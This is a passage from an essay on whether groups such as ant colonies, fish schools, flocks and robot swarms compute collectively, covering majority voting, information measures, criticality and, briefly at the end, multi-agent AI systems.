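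Engineers can produce the same ambiguity on purpose. *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) describes simple robots that gather through magnetic attraction. "Programming" seems a strange word for this, since loose magnets in a box also clump, but a standard model from statistical physics shows how clumping can be the execution of an algorithm.

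In one model, robots sit on a triangular grid, with at most one robot on each site, so each has up to six neighbours. At every step, the algorithm picks a robot and one of its neighbouring sites at random. If that site is empty, the robot moves there with probability λ⁻ᶜ, where *c* is the number of robots it is touching and λ is at least 1. When λ is 4, a robot that touches no others always moves, while one that touches two others moves on average once in 16 attempts.

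In the long run, the probability of finding the group in any particular arrangement is proportional to the weight

λᵉ,

where *e* is the number of touching pairs. To see why, compare two arrangements that differ by one robot's move. Suppose the robot has *c* contacts in the first and *d* in the second, and the other robots have *m* contacts among themselves. The weights are λᵐ⁺ᶜ and λᵐ⁺ᵈ. Multiplying each weight by the chance of leaving that arrangement, λ⁻ᶜ or λ⁻ᵈ, gives λᵐ in both cases, so moves in the two directions balance.

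Clumped arrangements have the largest weights, but there are far more scattered ones. On a grid of 100 sites whose opposite edges join up, three robots can form a triangle in 200 ways and can all stay apart in 133,600 ways. They form a triangle about 0.1% of the time when λ is 1, 5% of the time when it is 4, and 61% of the time when it is 20.

In very large groups the change is abrupt. The model is a version of the Ising model, which physicists have solved exactly on this grid. If robots fill half the sites, they stay spread out when λ is below 3 and separate into a dense region and a sparse one when λ is above 3.

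Magnets can do much the same job as a gathering algorithm without counting anything, because a robot is harder to shake loose when it is attached to more neighbours. The same event is then both physical clumping and a run of the algorithm, which has a theorem about when it succeeds.

In this case the sceptic seems to be right. A physicist and a computer scientist would use the same theorem and predict the same clumps. Where the robots start also has no lasting effect in the model, so the clump can't be the answer to a question about the starting arrangement. The model's only input is λ. The word "algorithm" tells us that an engineer wanted the robots to gather, so a scattered group is a failure, but it doesn't help us predict what they will do. That would change if, for example, the robots attracted one another more strongly in dim light. They would then clump only when the light was below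 a certain level, and the group could use the result.

### What a computational description has to add

A sceptic can fairly demand that describing a group as computing should let us predict something better, or more easily, than describing only its dynamics. The two descriptions can be compared on how well they predict at least three things: the group's errors, its response to unfamiliar inputs, and the effect of altering one of its parts.

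Errors help show which computation a group performs, because different computations go wrong on different occasions. If the five scouts follow the majority, a biologist who has recorded their first opinions can predict which emigrations will fail, but not if the scouts copy one another at random. Crutchfield and colleagues' model of moving particles similarly predicted how often the most successful rule for their voting cells would be right.

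The sceptic may answer that majority rule is itself a dynamical rule, so these predictions belong to the dynamics. That is true of any one group whose rule we know. But groups can find the majority by very different rules. Scouts could cancel opposite votes one at a time, or split their votes into halves and quarters as in Doty and colleagues' protocol, and both methods lead to the same choice. Someone who knows only that a colony finds the majority can predict its choice, and can also predict that switching between these methods would not change it. The second prediction is not obvious from a list of one colony's signals and responses.

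With the shortest-path theorem, anyone with a ruler can predict where the model mould will settle in a new maze without solving its equations. *Two Results on Slime Mold Computations* (2017) extends this well beyond mazes by showing that the same dynamics solve a wide class of *linear programs*, which are problems of finding the quantities that minimise a weighted sum while satisfying given linear conditions. But the rule that a soap film minimises area also covers frames that nobody has dipped before. Success with new inputs is therefore not enough to show that a system computes if a physical principle predicts that success just as easily.

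Altering a part can be a harder test. Bonifaci, Facca and colleagues mention that the mould may settle on a longer path if the flow term in the mould equation is |*Q*| raised to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2 and the tubes again have lengths 1 and 2, the mould settles on the short tube only if that tube starts more than a quarter as thick as the long one. Under the original equation, it settles on the short tube however thin that tube starts.

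An experimenter could therefore let a mould form both tubes and then pinch the short one to a tenth the thickness of the long one. If the short tube grows back and takes over, the description "finds the shortest path" has correctly predicted how the mould responds to damage. If the mould settles on the long tube, the description was true only of undisturbed moulds, and the variant equation would explain the failure better.

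## Is the group computing, or only its members?

Each of the five scouts inspects the nest sites and forms an opinion, so five separate computations may be finished before any scout signals. If the colony then picks the better site more often than one scout would, the reason may be the signalling or simply having five opinions instead of one, and evidence can distinguish these explanations.

### What the scouts gain from signalling

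The majority is right when three, four or five scouts are right. Any particular three are right and the other two wrong with probability 0.6³ × 0.4², and there are ten ways to choose the three. Adding the cases of four and five gives

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

A majority vote therefore finds the better site about 68.3% of the time. With 101 scouts of the same ability, it would do so about 98% of the time.

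The gain comes from pooling the scouts' preferences, which doesn't require them to signal to each other. A biologist could keep five ants apart, note which site each one prefers, and count.

Scouts that copy one another at random still choose the better site only 60% of the time, however much they interact. They need about 12 signals on average to agree when they start from a 3–2 split.

Under majority rule, signalling lets every scout act on the majority opinion. When the ants are apart and cannot signal, only the biologist knows what that opinion is. The signalling group therefore performs a computation, though a modest one, since a single scout that could see all five opinions would do just as well.

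The 68.3% also depends on the scouts making their mistakes independently. If the same misleading smells fooled all five, they would be right or wrong together, and the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

### Cutting communication

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel propose measuring the collective part of a computation by cutting all communication within a group and seeing how much the group's behaviour changes.

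For the scouts, the change is large. All five end up favouring the same site every time if they signal, but only about 9% of the time if they don't. Those figures are the same for majority rule and random copying, so a researcher who looked only at agreement would rate the two groups as equally collective. But cutting communication lowers a scout's chance of favouring the better site from 68.3% to 60% under majority rule and leaves it at 60% under random copying. To detect this difference, the researcher has to know which site is better and assume that finding it is the task.

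The test is also easier to run on a model than on animals. Ants that carry a load together feel one another's pulls through the load, so an experimenter can't block the signals while the ants keep carrying. The usual substitute is to test an animal alone, but a schooling fish on its own may be frightened, and may then do badly at a task it could manage when calm.

### Comparing a group with its members

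Comparing a group fairly with one of its members requires a task that both can attempt. *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024) notes that this is impossible for a brain and a neuron, but often possible for animals. Birds navigate both alone and in flocks, and ants carry small loads alone and large ones in teams. The roadmap proposes using puzzles of adjustable difficulty and measuring the ability of a group of a given size by the hardest puzzle it can solve.

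Whether a group does better than its members depends on which member it is compared with. Suppose one of the five scouts is an expert who is right 80% of the time, while the others are still right 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right about 75% of the time. The group does better than its average member, but it would do even better by following the expert.

A simple vote is a useful second standard, because a group that beats it must be doing more than counting votes equally, though perhaps not much more. For example, the best way to combine these five opinions is to give the expert's vote about 3.4 times the weight of an ordinary one, so that the others overrule the expert only when all four disagree with it. This weighted vote is right 80.5% of the time, barely more often than the expert alone.

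Chance can also make an ordinary member look like an expert. If five scouts who are each right 60% of the time make ten choices apiece, the highest score among them averages about 7.7 out of ten. A biologist who compared the group's score with that one would wrongly conclude that the group did worse than its best member. Identifying the best member in one set of trials and comparing it with the group in another avoids this error.

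### Measuring how much members depend on one another

Often nobody knows the right answer, so researchers have looked for measures that don't need one. Twomey, Hartnett and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for structure in collective systems*, start from the cost of describing a group. Recording each member separately takes Σ*H*(*X*ᵢ) bits on average, where *H*(*X*ᵢ) is the uncertainty about member *i*. A joint record can be shorter if the members depend on one another. For example, anyone who knows the position of a light switch doesn't also need to record whether the lamp is on. The *relative redundancy* is the fraction saved:

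*r* = 1 − *H*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) / Σ*H*(*X*ᵢ).

The score is 0 if the members are independent and 1 − 1/*n* if all *n* behave identically. Two identically behaving fish therefore score 0.5 and a hundred score 0.99, which fits the intuition that a large school is more collective than a pair. Twomey and colleagues expect a swarm of gnats to score low and fireflies that flash together to score high.

Suppose each site is equally likely to be the better one. Before the five scouts signal, *r* is about 0.002, slightly above zero because they have all inspected the same sites. Once they agree, recording their choices separately takes five bits and recording them together takes one, so *r* is 0.8, whether they agreed through majority rule or random copying. It would also be high for five ants that never signalled but all ran from the same bright light.

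Calculating *r* directly also requires a lot of data. Five scouts have 32 possible combinations of opinions, but 20 scouts have more than a million, too many for a biologist to observe each one often enough to estimate its probability. For continuous behaviour such as swimming, Twomey and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on *r* from the correlations between members.

### Information that no member has

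Relative redundancy also can't distinguish members that share the same information from members whose information is useful only in combination. Suppose a tree and a nest are each on the left or right of a path. One ant knows only which side the tree is on. Another knows only whether the nest is on the same side as the tree. Neither ant knows which side the nest is on, but together they have enough information to work it out.

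This is the *exclusive or* (XOR) function from logic, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If left and right are equally likely, and so are "same side" and "opposite side", each ant's knowledge alone provides 0 bits about the nest's side. Together they provide 1 bit, all of it *synergy*. The value of *r* is 1/3 for the two facts and the nest's side, and also for three ants of which two always agree and the third ignores them.

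*Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, separates the two situations. It divides what two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ reveal about a target *Y* into a part *R* that either source provides, parts *U*₁ and *U*₂ that only one of them provides, and the synergy *S*:

*I*(*Y*; *X*₁, *X*₂) = *R* + *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *S*,
*I*(*Y*; *X*₁) = *R* + *U*₁,
*I*(*Y*; *X*₂) = *R* + *U*₂.

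In the tree example, the last two quantities are zero, so *R*, *U*₁ and *U*₂ must be zero and *S* must be 1 bit. In most cases the three equations don't determine the four unknowns, so researchers must define one part separately, usually *R*. They have not agreed on a definition.

The amount of synergy also depends on the question. When a scout adopts the majority opinion of three independent scouts, each opinion alone provides 0.189 bits about the outcome, or 0.57 bits in total. All three together provide 1 bit, so much of the information is synergy. But each of the five scouts' opinions provides about 0.029 bits about which site is better, or 0.145 bits in total, while the five together provide only 0.135 because they partly repeat one another. The opinions are therefore synergistic about which site has the majority, but combining them to judge which site is better mostly averages out the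 scouts' mistakes.

Even a full bit of synergy doesn't show that a group computes. If the two ants never meet, their knowledge is just as synergistic, but neither can use it to get home. An experimenter would also have to show that what the ants do afterwards depends on both facts.

### A school that finds the shade

Golden shiners are small freshwater fish that prefer dark water. In *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*, Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013) studied how the fish find dark water when the pattern of light keeps changing. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Sensing*, larger groups were much better at finding dark regions, but individual fish could hardly detect the direction in which the light was changing, whatever the size of their group.

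Biologists had expected schooling to help in the way voting helps the scouts. Under this "many wrongs" hypothesis, each fish has a rough idea of which way is darker, and swimming together averages out the errors. But averaging can't create information that no fish has. If each scout were right only half the time, a majority vote would also be right half the time.

Berdahl and colleagues concluded that the school's ability came mainly from interaction. A shiner swims fast in bright light and slowly in dim light, and it turns towards its neighbours. If the left side of a school is in shade and the right side is in bright light, the fish on the left slow down and stay near the shade. The fish on the right speed up and turn left, towards their neighbours. The whole school therefore swings towards the dark, although each fish has responded only to the brightness where it is and to the fish around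 it.

A lone shiner with the same speed rule would also spend extra time in the dark, because it would swim more slowly there. But it would get there by luck, since the rule doesn't determine which way it turns. In a school, a shiner can use its neighbours' positions to choose a direction.

Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, ran a similar experiment with groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 shiners. A projector above a tank of about 1.8 by 1 metres cast a dark spot that drifted across the bottom at 5.7 centimetres per second through a flickering grey pattern. They tested each group size in five runs of five minutes. They scored each group by dividing the average darkness where its fish swam by the darkness the same paths would have had if the light had stayed at its average over time.

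Puckett and colleagues confirmed the mechanism but not the effect of group size. When several neighbours lay in the same direction, the shiners accelerated towards them, and they showed little sign of following the light gradient itself. But larger schools did not score significantly higher. Puckett and colleagues suggest that their fish, which were 5.3 centimetres long instead of 4.9, formed schools too big for the dark spot. A school of 128 fish did about as well as a school of that area could. This explanation accounts less well for why 64 fish did no better than 16, since smaller schools had more room to improve. With only five runs per size, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement. The smallest group had 16 fish, so the experiment couldn't compare a school with a lone shiner.

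The same researchers tested rummy-nose tetras (*Hemigrammus bleheri*), a different species from the rummy-nose tetras in Crosato and colleagues' study of U-turns. The tetras tracked the spot better than the shiners because each tetra could sense which way was darker. So finding the direction of shade doesn't always take a group, even though shiners need a school to do it.

### Evolving a school on a computer

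Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues (2015) based their model of foraging fish in *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* on the shiner experiments. Five hundred simulated fish swim among moving patches of food. Each fish slows down where food is plentiful but cannot sense which direction leads to more. A fish's chance of reproducing depends on how much food it encounters, and its offspring inherit its traits with small mutations. These traits are its normal speed, how strongly it responds to food, and how far away a neighbour can be and still attract it.

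The fish soon evolved to respond to distant neighbours. Their average fitness was about five times that of populations that the researchers kept asocial, and their fitness varied about a quarter as much relative to the average. Even asocial fish slow down where food is plentiful, so crowds form there. The descendants of a single mutant that swims towards these crowds can therefore take over an asocial population.

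The fivefold figure doesn't measure the effect of interaction alone, because the asocial populations also evolved different speeds. Hein and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by removing the attraction between evolved fish and leaving their other traits unchanged, which amounts to cutting communication in a model. Fish then arrived at a patch at a constant rate, whereas with attraction the arrival rate increased as the crowd grew.

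When the environment had two patches of different sizes, the fish divided themselves between the patches in proportion to size, although no fish could measure a patch or tell how many there were. Hein and colleagues call this physical computation in a formal sense, because the density of neighbours represents an estimate of how good each place is. But when the fish ate patches quickly, the density of neighbours no longer indicated where food would be next, and selection for sociality became much weaker.

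These results come from a simulation, so they don't show that shiners evolved this way or that a real school would gain anything like a factor of five.

### One ant or a whole colony

A *Temnothorax* ant can choose a nest by itself, so its choices can be compared with those of a whole colony. The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave lone ants and whole colonies a choice between two nests or among eight, half of them poor. Lone ants did much worse with eight nests than with two, while colonies did about equally well with either number.

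The likely reason is that a lone ant has to visit and compare many nests, while most ants in a colony visit only one or two, and the colony compares nests through competition between recruiters. The colony therefore doesn't just add up the choices that lone ants would have made. If lone ants chose at random when faced with eight nests, a vote among them would also be random.

Colonies can also avoid a reasoning mistake that lone ants make. An ant's preference between nest A and nest B shouldn't change when a third nest, worse than both, is added. Sasaki and Pratt found that lone ants sometimes do change their preference, but colonies tend to keep theirs. Again, the ants in a colony usually reach a quorum before many of them have visited enough nests to make the mistake.

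Individual shiners barely sense the direction of shade, but a lone ant can compare nests when there are only two. The colony's advantage is that it can compare more nests without overloading any ant.

### A T-shaped load in a maze

Ants and people are unusual in being able to carry large loads together, so researchers can give both the same puzzle. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load fits through only if the carriers turn it in a particular, roundabout sequence, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

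The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes an experiment in which ants and people tried to move a load through mazes of the same shape. The mazes came in different sizes for single ants, groups of about 7 and groups of about 80, and for single people, groups of 6 to 9 and groups of 26. The longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) mistook the load for food and tried to take it to their nest. People held the load by handles that measured how hard they pulled. Some groups of people could talk, while others had to keep silent, make no gestures, and wear surgical masks and sunglasses so that, like the ants, they could communicate only by pulling.

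Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, summarises the success rates.

| Who carried the load | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very rarely |
| About 7 ants | About half the time |
| About 80 ants | Always, given enough attempts |
| One person | About 60% in under 13 attempts |
| People who could not communicate freely | About 17% in under 13 attempts |
| People who could talk | About 75% in under 13 attempts |

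The figures for ants and people use different limits, so they show how each species' performance changes with group size, not which species is better. On average, people did better than ants, although the best groups of ants beat the worst human solvers.

A group of 80 ants can solve a puzzle that almost no single ant can. Dreyer and colleagues reproduced the ants' performance in a simulation with two rules. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds it becomes a follower and pulls in the direction the load is already moving. In a large group, a few newcomers can't easily change that direction, so the load keeps going, slides along a wall and often reaches the opening. A small group's load wanders at random and gets stuck in dead ends. The steady motion acts as a short-term memory of where the load was heading, so no ant has to remember it.

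*Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) tested, in the same species, whether many small pulls simply average out into a smooth one. When ants carrying food meet an obstacle, the load starts to swing from side to side along it, which helps them get round. This swinging does not appear in a model where every ant knows the way to the nest and the load follows their average pull. It appears when some ants pull towards the nest and others pull in the direction the load is already moving. The averaging model is in effect a group with its communication cut, since its ants do not respond to the load's motion.

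Individual ants also contribute knowledge of the route, not just strength. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, describes this in *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. He explains that collective motion carries a load over rocks but would leave it stuck in a dead end. Individual ants that know the way then free it.

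### Why people did worse together

The silent groups of people did much worse than single people, although they too combined their efforts. The force measurements show that a few people began pulling, the load went where most of them pulled, and everyone else then joined in. This is close to a majority vote among the first to act. The maze was full of wrong moves that looked right, and a majority vote makes things worse when voters are usually wrong. If five people were each right 40% of the time, their majority would be right only 32% of the time.

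The votes also weren't independent. Dreyer and colleagues think people may have pulled for the move they expected others to choose, even if they privately preferred another. People who do this quickly agree on the most obvious option, much as the scouts come to agree through random copying without becoming more accurate.

Talking removed the disadvantage, and groups that discussed a move for tens of seconds before making it did slightly better than single people. But the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that these groups performed close to the level of their average member and worse than the best single solvers. They seem to have been bad at recognising which of them understood the puzzle.

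### Which groups do what no member does?

The large teams of ants are the clearest case of the group itself computing. Single ants nearly always fail at the puzzle, the teams always succeed eventually, and a simulation whose ants know nothing about the maze reproduces the difference. Voting can't explain the teams' success either, because hardly any ant has a correct solution to vote for.

There is strong evidence that a school of shiners can turn towards shade its members can't locate, since two experiments found that individual fish largely fail to follow the light gradient. The evidence that bigger schools do it better is mixed. A lone *Temnothorax* ant can choose between nests, but a colony can choose among many more than one ant can handle.

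The people who talked surely exchanged and combined information, and much of their computing may have happened in the conversation. But some people solved the maze better alone, so the result gives no reason to think the group had an ability its members lacked. To find such an ability, researchers would need a puzzle in which each person sees only part of the maze, so that nobody could solve it without the others, as with the two ants and the tree.

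## Does being near a tipping point show that a group computes?

For a group to do something that none of its members can do alone, what one member notices must affect the others. Many physicists think this works best near a *critical point*, the boundary between two kinds of group behaviour, where small changes can have large effects. *Social Physics* (2026) describes the "criticality hypothesis" that fish schools, bird flocks and insect swarms operate near such a point and so process information as well as they can. If that is right, biologists might recognise a computing group by measuring how close it is to its critical point, even if they don't know what it is computing.

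### Why physics suggests it

The atoms in hot iron point in random magnetic directions, but they line up when the iron cools below about 770 °C. Turning one atom affects only its near neighbours well above that temperature, and well below it the neighbours keep each atom aligned. An atom's influence reaches furthest near 770 °C, where a weak outside magnet also has its largest effect.

Alarms in a school of fish can behave similarly. Suppose each startled fish startles *b* others on average. If *b* is below 1 and the school is large, one startle leads to an average of 1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*) startled fish. That is 2 fish when *b* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The critical point is at *b* = 1, above which a single alarm can spread through the whole school. Far above it, one startled fish has much the same effect as two, because nearly every fish flees either way.

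*Fisher information* measures this kind of sensitivity. If *p*(*x*|θ) is the probability of finding a group in state *x* when some condition has the value θ, then

*F*(θ) = Σ *p*(*x*|θ) [∂ ln *p*(*x*|θ)/∂θ]².

It is large when a small change in θ greatly alters the probabilities, so an observer could estimate θ precisely by watching the group.

Suppose the five scouts keep changing their minds, and each list of opinions has a probability proportional to *w*ᵃ*e*ʰⁿ. Here *a* is the number of pairs who agree, *n* is the number who favour north, *w* is the strength of their influence on one another and *h* is a slight outside push towards north. The Fisher information about *h* is then the variance of *n*. With no push, it is 1.25 if the scouts ignore one another (*w* = 1), 3.0 if *w* is 1.5 and 4.8 if *w* is 2. Interaction therefore makes the scouts more sensitive to a push, but their sensitivity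 has no peak and keeps rising towards 6.25 as *w* grows. A very large group does have a peak, since members who strongly influence one another would take practically forever to change sides.

### The edge of chaos

The idea that computation works best near a tipping point became popular through cellular automata. Christopher Langton described each two-state rule by a number λ, the fraction of entries in its table that produce a 1. As λ rises from 0 to 1/2, typical rules produce frozen patterns, then repeating ones, then long-lived complicated ones, and finally apparent chaos. Langton argued that computing requires both storing information and sending it over long distances, and that rules are most likely to do both near the transition to chaos.

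Norman Packard tested this in 1988 by evolving rules for the density task, the majority problem for a ring of cells. The rules clustered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to where Packard had located the two transitions. He concluded that evolution favours rules near the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993, *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*) ran a similar search 30 times and found no rules in either region. Their rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57. They point out that the task treats 1s and 0s alike, so a rule that does it well should produce them about equally often, which puts λ near 1/2. A well-known hand-designed rule has a λ of exactly 1/2, in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range, but it doesn't behave chaotically. It left 98% of cells in the correct state, while no evolved rule got above 95%.

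In a companion paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber suggest that Packard's clusters came from his search method, which kept adding new random rules and had a higher mutation rate. They object that nobody had defined the "edge of chaos" precisely enough to test the general claim, and that the best λ depends on the task. They do not claim to have disproved a link between computation and phase transitions. Earlier work had found that the patterns produced by a simple equation become abruptly more complex at the onset of chaos.

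### Nudging a team of ants

Animal groups are often too small to have a sharp transition. For such small groups, *How many more is different?* (2025) defines a *critical numerosity* as a group size at which the distribution of the group's behaviour gains or loses a peak. For example, if *w* is 1.5, a group of three or four scouts is most likely to be split, but in a group of five the most likely counts are 0 and 5.

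Longhorn crazy ants go through a change like this as more of them carry a load. Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, coated silicone rings with cat food and attached each ring to a hinged rod, so that the ants could only swing it back and forth. Two to four ants moved a small ring erratically, and its most common speed was zero. Thirty or more moved a large ring steadily one way and then the other, so the distribution of speeds had two peaks. The motion changed from erratic to steady at around 15 to 20 ants.

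A robot then pushed the load against its direction of motion about as hard as two or three ants would. Five seconds after the push ended, the researchers compared the load's position with that of unpushed loads at the same stage. The smallest teams had reacted at once but soon lost the new direction, and the largest had mostly carried on as before. The push had the greatest lasting effect on teams averaging 18 ants.

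This is unusually direct evidence, because the experimenters changed the group size and applied the push themselves. But they tested only four ring sizes, with averages of 3, 18, 34 and 54 ants, so the true peak could be well above or below 18. Chatterjee and colleagues rely on a simulation to place it at about 20, which is also the typical size of a carrying team in nature.

High sensitivity helps these ants if newcomers know the way to the nest, but it would presumably make them just as easy to mislead. In the maze with the T-shaped load, the largest teams of the same species seem to have succeeded because a few newcomers could hardly change their direction. That experiment had no teams of about 20, so we don't know whether they would have done worse, but it suggests that being easy to steer is not best for every task.

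### Macaques that could fight more

The macaques that Flack observed at Yerkes seem to be near a critical point but not at it. Researchers analysed 994 fights among the 48 mature animals, noting who joined each fight and in what order. Each fight involved between 2 and 31 of them.

The researchers fitted two models. The first has the same form as the Ising model and reproduces how often each animal fights and how often each pair appears in the same fight. In the second, each animal that joins a fight has some chance of drawing in each of the others, much as one startled fish startles another. Both models gave roughly the right number of fights of each size, while a model in which the animals joined independently did not.

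Sensitivity here means how much the average fight grows when every animal becomes slightly more inclined to join. In the first model this is a Fisher information, and it was about twice what it would have been if the animals had ignored one another. The researchers then simulated groups in which some animals fought continuously. In both models, sensitivity levelled off once three to five animals did so. Two or three of the most influential animals were enough to bring the group close to the critical point.

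The researchers suggest that the macaques can adjust how close their group is to the tipping point. Policing keeps fights small and the group stable. If conditions became uncertain, more large fights might break up old alliances and let the group reorganise. This is a hypothesis, since nobody tested it by making the real animals fight more.

It is also unclear what the group would be computing. A group in which one macaque's bad mood sets off a brawl is very sensitive, but the size of the brawl, unlike the peaceful signals, may not give the macaques any information they need.

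### Starlings and their speed

In a flock of starlings, birds far apart tend to speed up and slow down together, and the distance over which they do so grows with the size of the flock. They also tend to turn together over long distances, but that doesn't require a critical point. No direction is special to the flock, so nothing pulls the birds back when they all turn. A change in speed does meet a pull back, because each bird has a speed at which it flies best.

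Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Social interactions dominate speed control in driving natural flocks toward criticality*, explained this with a model in which each bird copies its neighbours with strength *J* and returns to its preferred speed with strength *g*. If each bird copies *n* neighbours at a typical distance *r*, changes in speed are correlated over a distance of about

ξ = *r*√(*Jn*/*g*).

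The length ξ becomes infinite at the critical point, *g* = 0. For real flocks, the researchers estimated *g*/(*Jn*) at about 0.001, which makes ξ roughly 30 times the distance between neighbours. They concluded that the flocks were very close to the critical point.

*Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (Cavagna, Culla and colleagues, 2021) uses data on flocks of 10 to 3,000 birds and reaches a different conclusion. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. The birds in a flock nearly all fly the same way, so the flock is far from the boundary between ordered and disordered flight. The earlier model also fits small flocks poorly. If *g* is weak enough to explain the correlations in the largest flocks, random changes push small flocks in the model to implausibly high speeds, whereas real flocks average about 12 metres per second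 whatever their size.

Cavagna and colleagues propose that birds hardly resist small departures from their preferred speed but strongly resist large ones. This produces the long-range correlations without fine tuning, as long as there is little noise. Their model still has a critical point at zero noise, so a flock gets close to it just by flying in good order. The correlations therefore fit both a finely tuned flock and one that needs no tuning, and neither model shows that the birds use them to decide anything.

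### Fish that stay below the critical point

In *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021) studied how alarms spread among 40 young golden shiners. Now and then a fish startled for no visible reason, and sometimes others followed. The researchers compared schools before and after a substance from injured fish skin, which signals danger, entered the water. Afterwards the fish swam closer together, typically 0.68 body lengths from their nearest neighbour instead of 1.23, and their alarms spread further.

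The team built a model from these data to estimate how much larger the response would be if two fish startled at first instead of one. The difference was 3.5% of the school under normal conditions and 5.8% after the alarm substance. It could have reached about 20% if the fish had been only 0.3 to 0.4 body lengths apart, which is about as close as their bodies allow. Both kinds of school were therefore below the critical point, though the alarmed ones were nearer to it.

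Staying below the critical point may be sensible. A fish wastes energy if it flees from nothing and may die if it ignores a predator. When Poel and colleagues weighed these two risks in simulations, the best spacing depended on the surroundings. In safe or noisy water, the fish did best about two body lengths apart, where they had a good view and ignored most false alarms. In very dangerous water, they did best near the critical point or beyond it. The critical point itself was best only between these extremes, because the difference between one startled fish and several mattered most there. These comparisons depend on the model, since the experiments had no real predator and every recorded alarm began with a single fish.

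Other fish also seem to adjust their distance from a tipping point. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of Stress-Induced Critical State in Schooling Fish*, report that stress changes how strongly rummy-nose tetras respond to one another and moves large groups into a critical state, while small groups are already near it. The stress could be a sudden increase in light, according to the Laboratoire de Physique Théorique (2025), one of the laboratories involved. The large groups had 25 fish and the small groups had 10 (Techno-Science, *When stress strengthens collective intelligence*). The researchers think fish in small groups are already more stressed because they have fewer companions to calm them.

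*Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) concludes that the way turns spread through schools is consistent with the schools being near a critical point. Since the shiners were below their critical point, it seems unlikely that all schools keep to one best position relative to it.

### Models that look critical for other reasons

Apart from the ant experiment, most of this evidence comes from fitting a model to observations and finding that the model is nearly critical. A fitted model can be nearly critical even when the group is not. In *On the criticality of inferred models*, Mastromatteo and Marsili (2011) explain that sensitivity and Fisher information are the same quantity in the usual models. Near a critical point, small changes in a model's settings greatly change its predictions, so data can distinguish many more models there than elsewhere. Fitted models therefore tend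 to lie near critical points. Mastromatteo and Marsili showed this with simulated events from a process that has no true phase transition. The fitted model came closest to a critical point when they divided time into intervals of the most sensible length for analysing the data.

An unrecorded cause can have a similar effect, as *Criticality and dynamical scaling in living systems* (2017) notes. Suppose 100 ants never interact, but each is active with probability 0.6 in sunshine and 0.4 under cloud, and the two are equally common. The variance of the number of active ants is 124, compared with 25 if each ant were always active with probability 0.5. Someone who didn't record the weather would attribute the difference to interaction, and would use a model that overestimates the ants' sensitivity to a slight outside push by a factor of about five.

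Even a real transition may be of the wrong kind. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026) finds that models fitted to neurons show several accepted signs of criticality even though they are near a first-order transition, an abrupt jump like the freezing of water.

The macaque study partly addresses this objection. The researchers generated artificial fights among independent animals, fitted their first model to them, and found that the model did not exaggerate the sensitivity. This doesn't rule out an unrecorded cause, but the macaques lived in an enclosure with few outside disturbances.

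### Which changes should a group respond to?

Iron at its critical temperature is extremely sensitive but computes nothing, so being near a critical point is not evidence that a group computes. It isn't a general requirement for computing either, given the shiners below their critical point and the hand-designed rule for the density task.

A group that computes has to respond to some changes and ignore others. Under majority rule, if one of the five scouts switches from north to south, the result changes when the vote was 3–2 for north but not when it was 5–0. Under random copying, the same switch lowers north's chance of winning by 1/5 in both cases. This difference makes majority rule more accurate, but a single figure for overall sensitivity would not show it.

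Being near a critical point is best seen as a condition that helps a group with certain tasks, especially when a few members know something important and false alarms are rare or do little harm. Experimenters could test this with the ants by letting teams of different sizes carry food home while a robot pushes the load. Teams of about 20 should gain the most when the pushes are usually towards the nest and lose the most when the pushes are in random directions. With random pushes, larger teams should get home more reliably.

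## Do groups of AI agents compute as groups?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. An AI agent is a language model set to work on a task, usually with instructions, some memory and access to tools. Developers often run several agents together so that the agents can divide work, debate an answer or check one another. Each agent runs on a constructed computer, so the agents are clearly computing. The question is whether the group also carries out a computation of its own.

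Groups of AI agents are in some ways easier to study than ant colonies. Agents usually send each other messages in ordinary language, which researchers can read. Researchers can also run the same group hundreds of times from the same starting point, or change one word in a message and see what happens. They can cut communication between agents with a line of code, which is hard to do with ants carrying a load together.

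In other ways it is harder, because the agents in a group are often copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that averaging *n* opinions reduces their variance from σ² to σ²/*n* if the errors are uncorrelated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*],

which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, four agents remove 37.5% of the variance, and a million agents remove barely 50%.

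A single agent may also be able to do the whole task. If four agents pass an exam together, each of them might have passed it alone, so their success doesn't by itself show that they computed as a group. A team of crazy ants getting a T-shaped load through a maze is better evidence of group computation, because a lone ant hardly ever manages it.

### Guessing a number together

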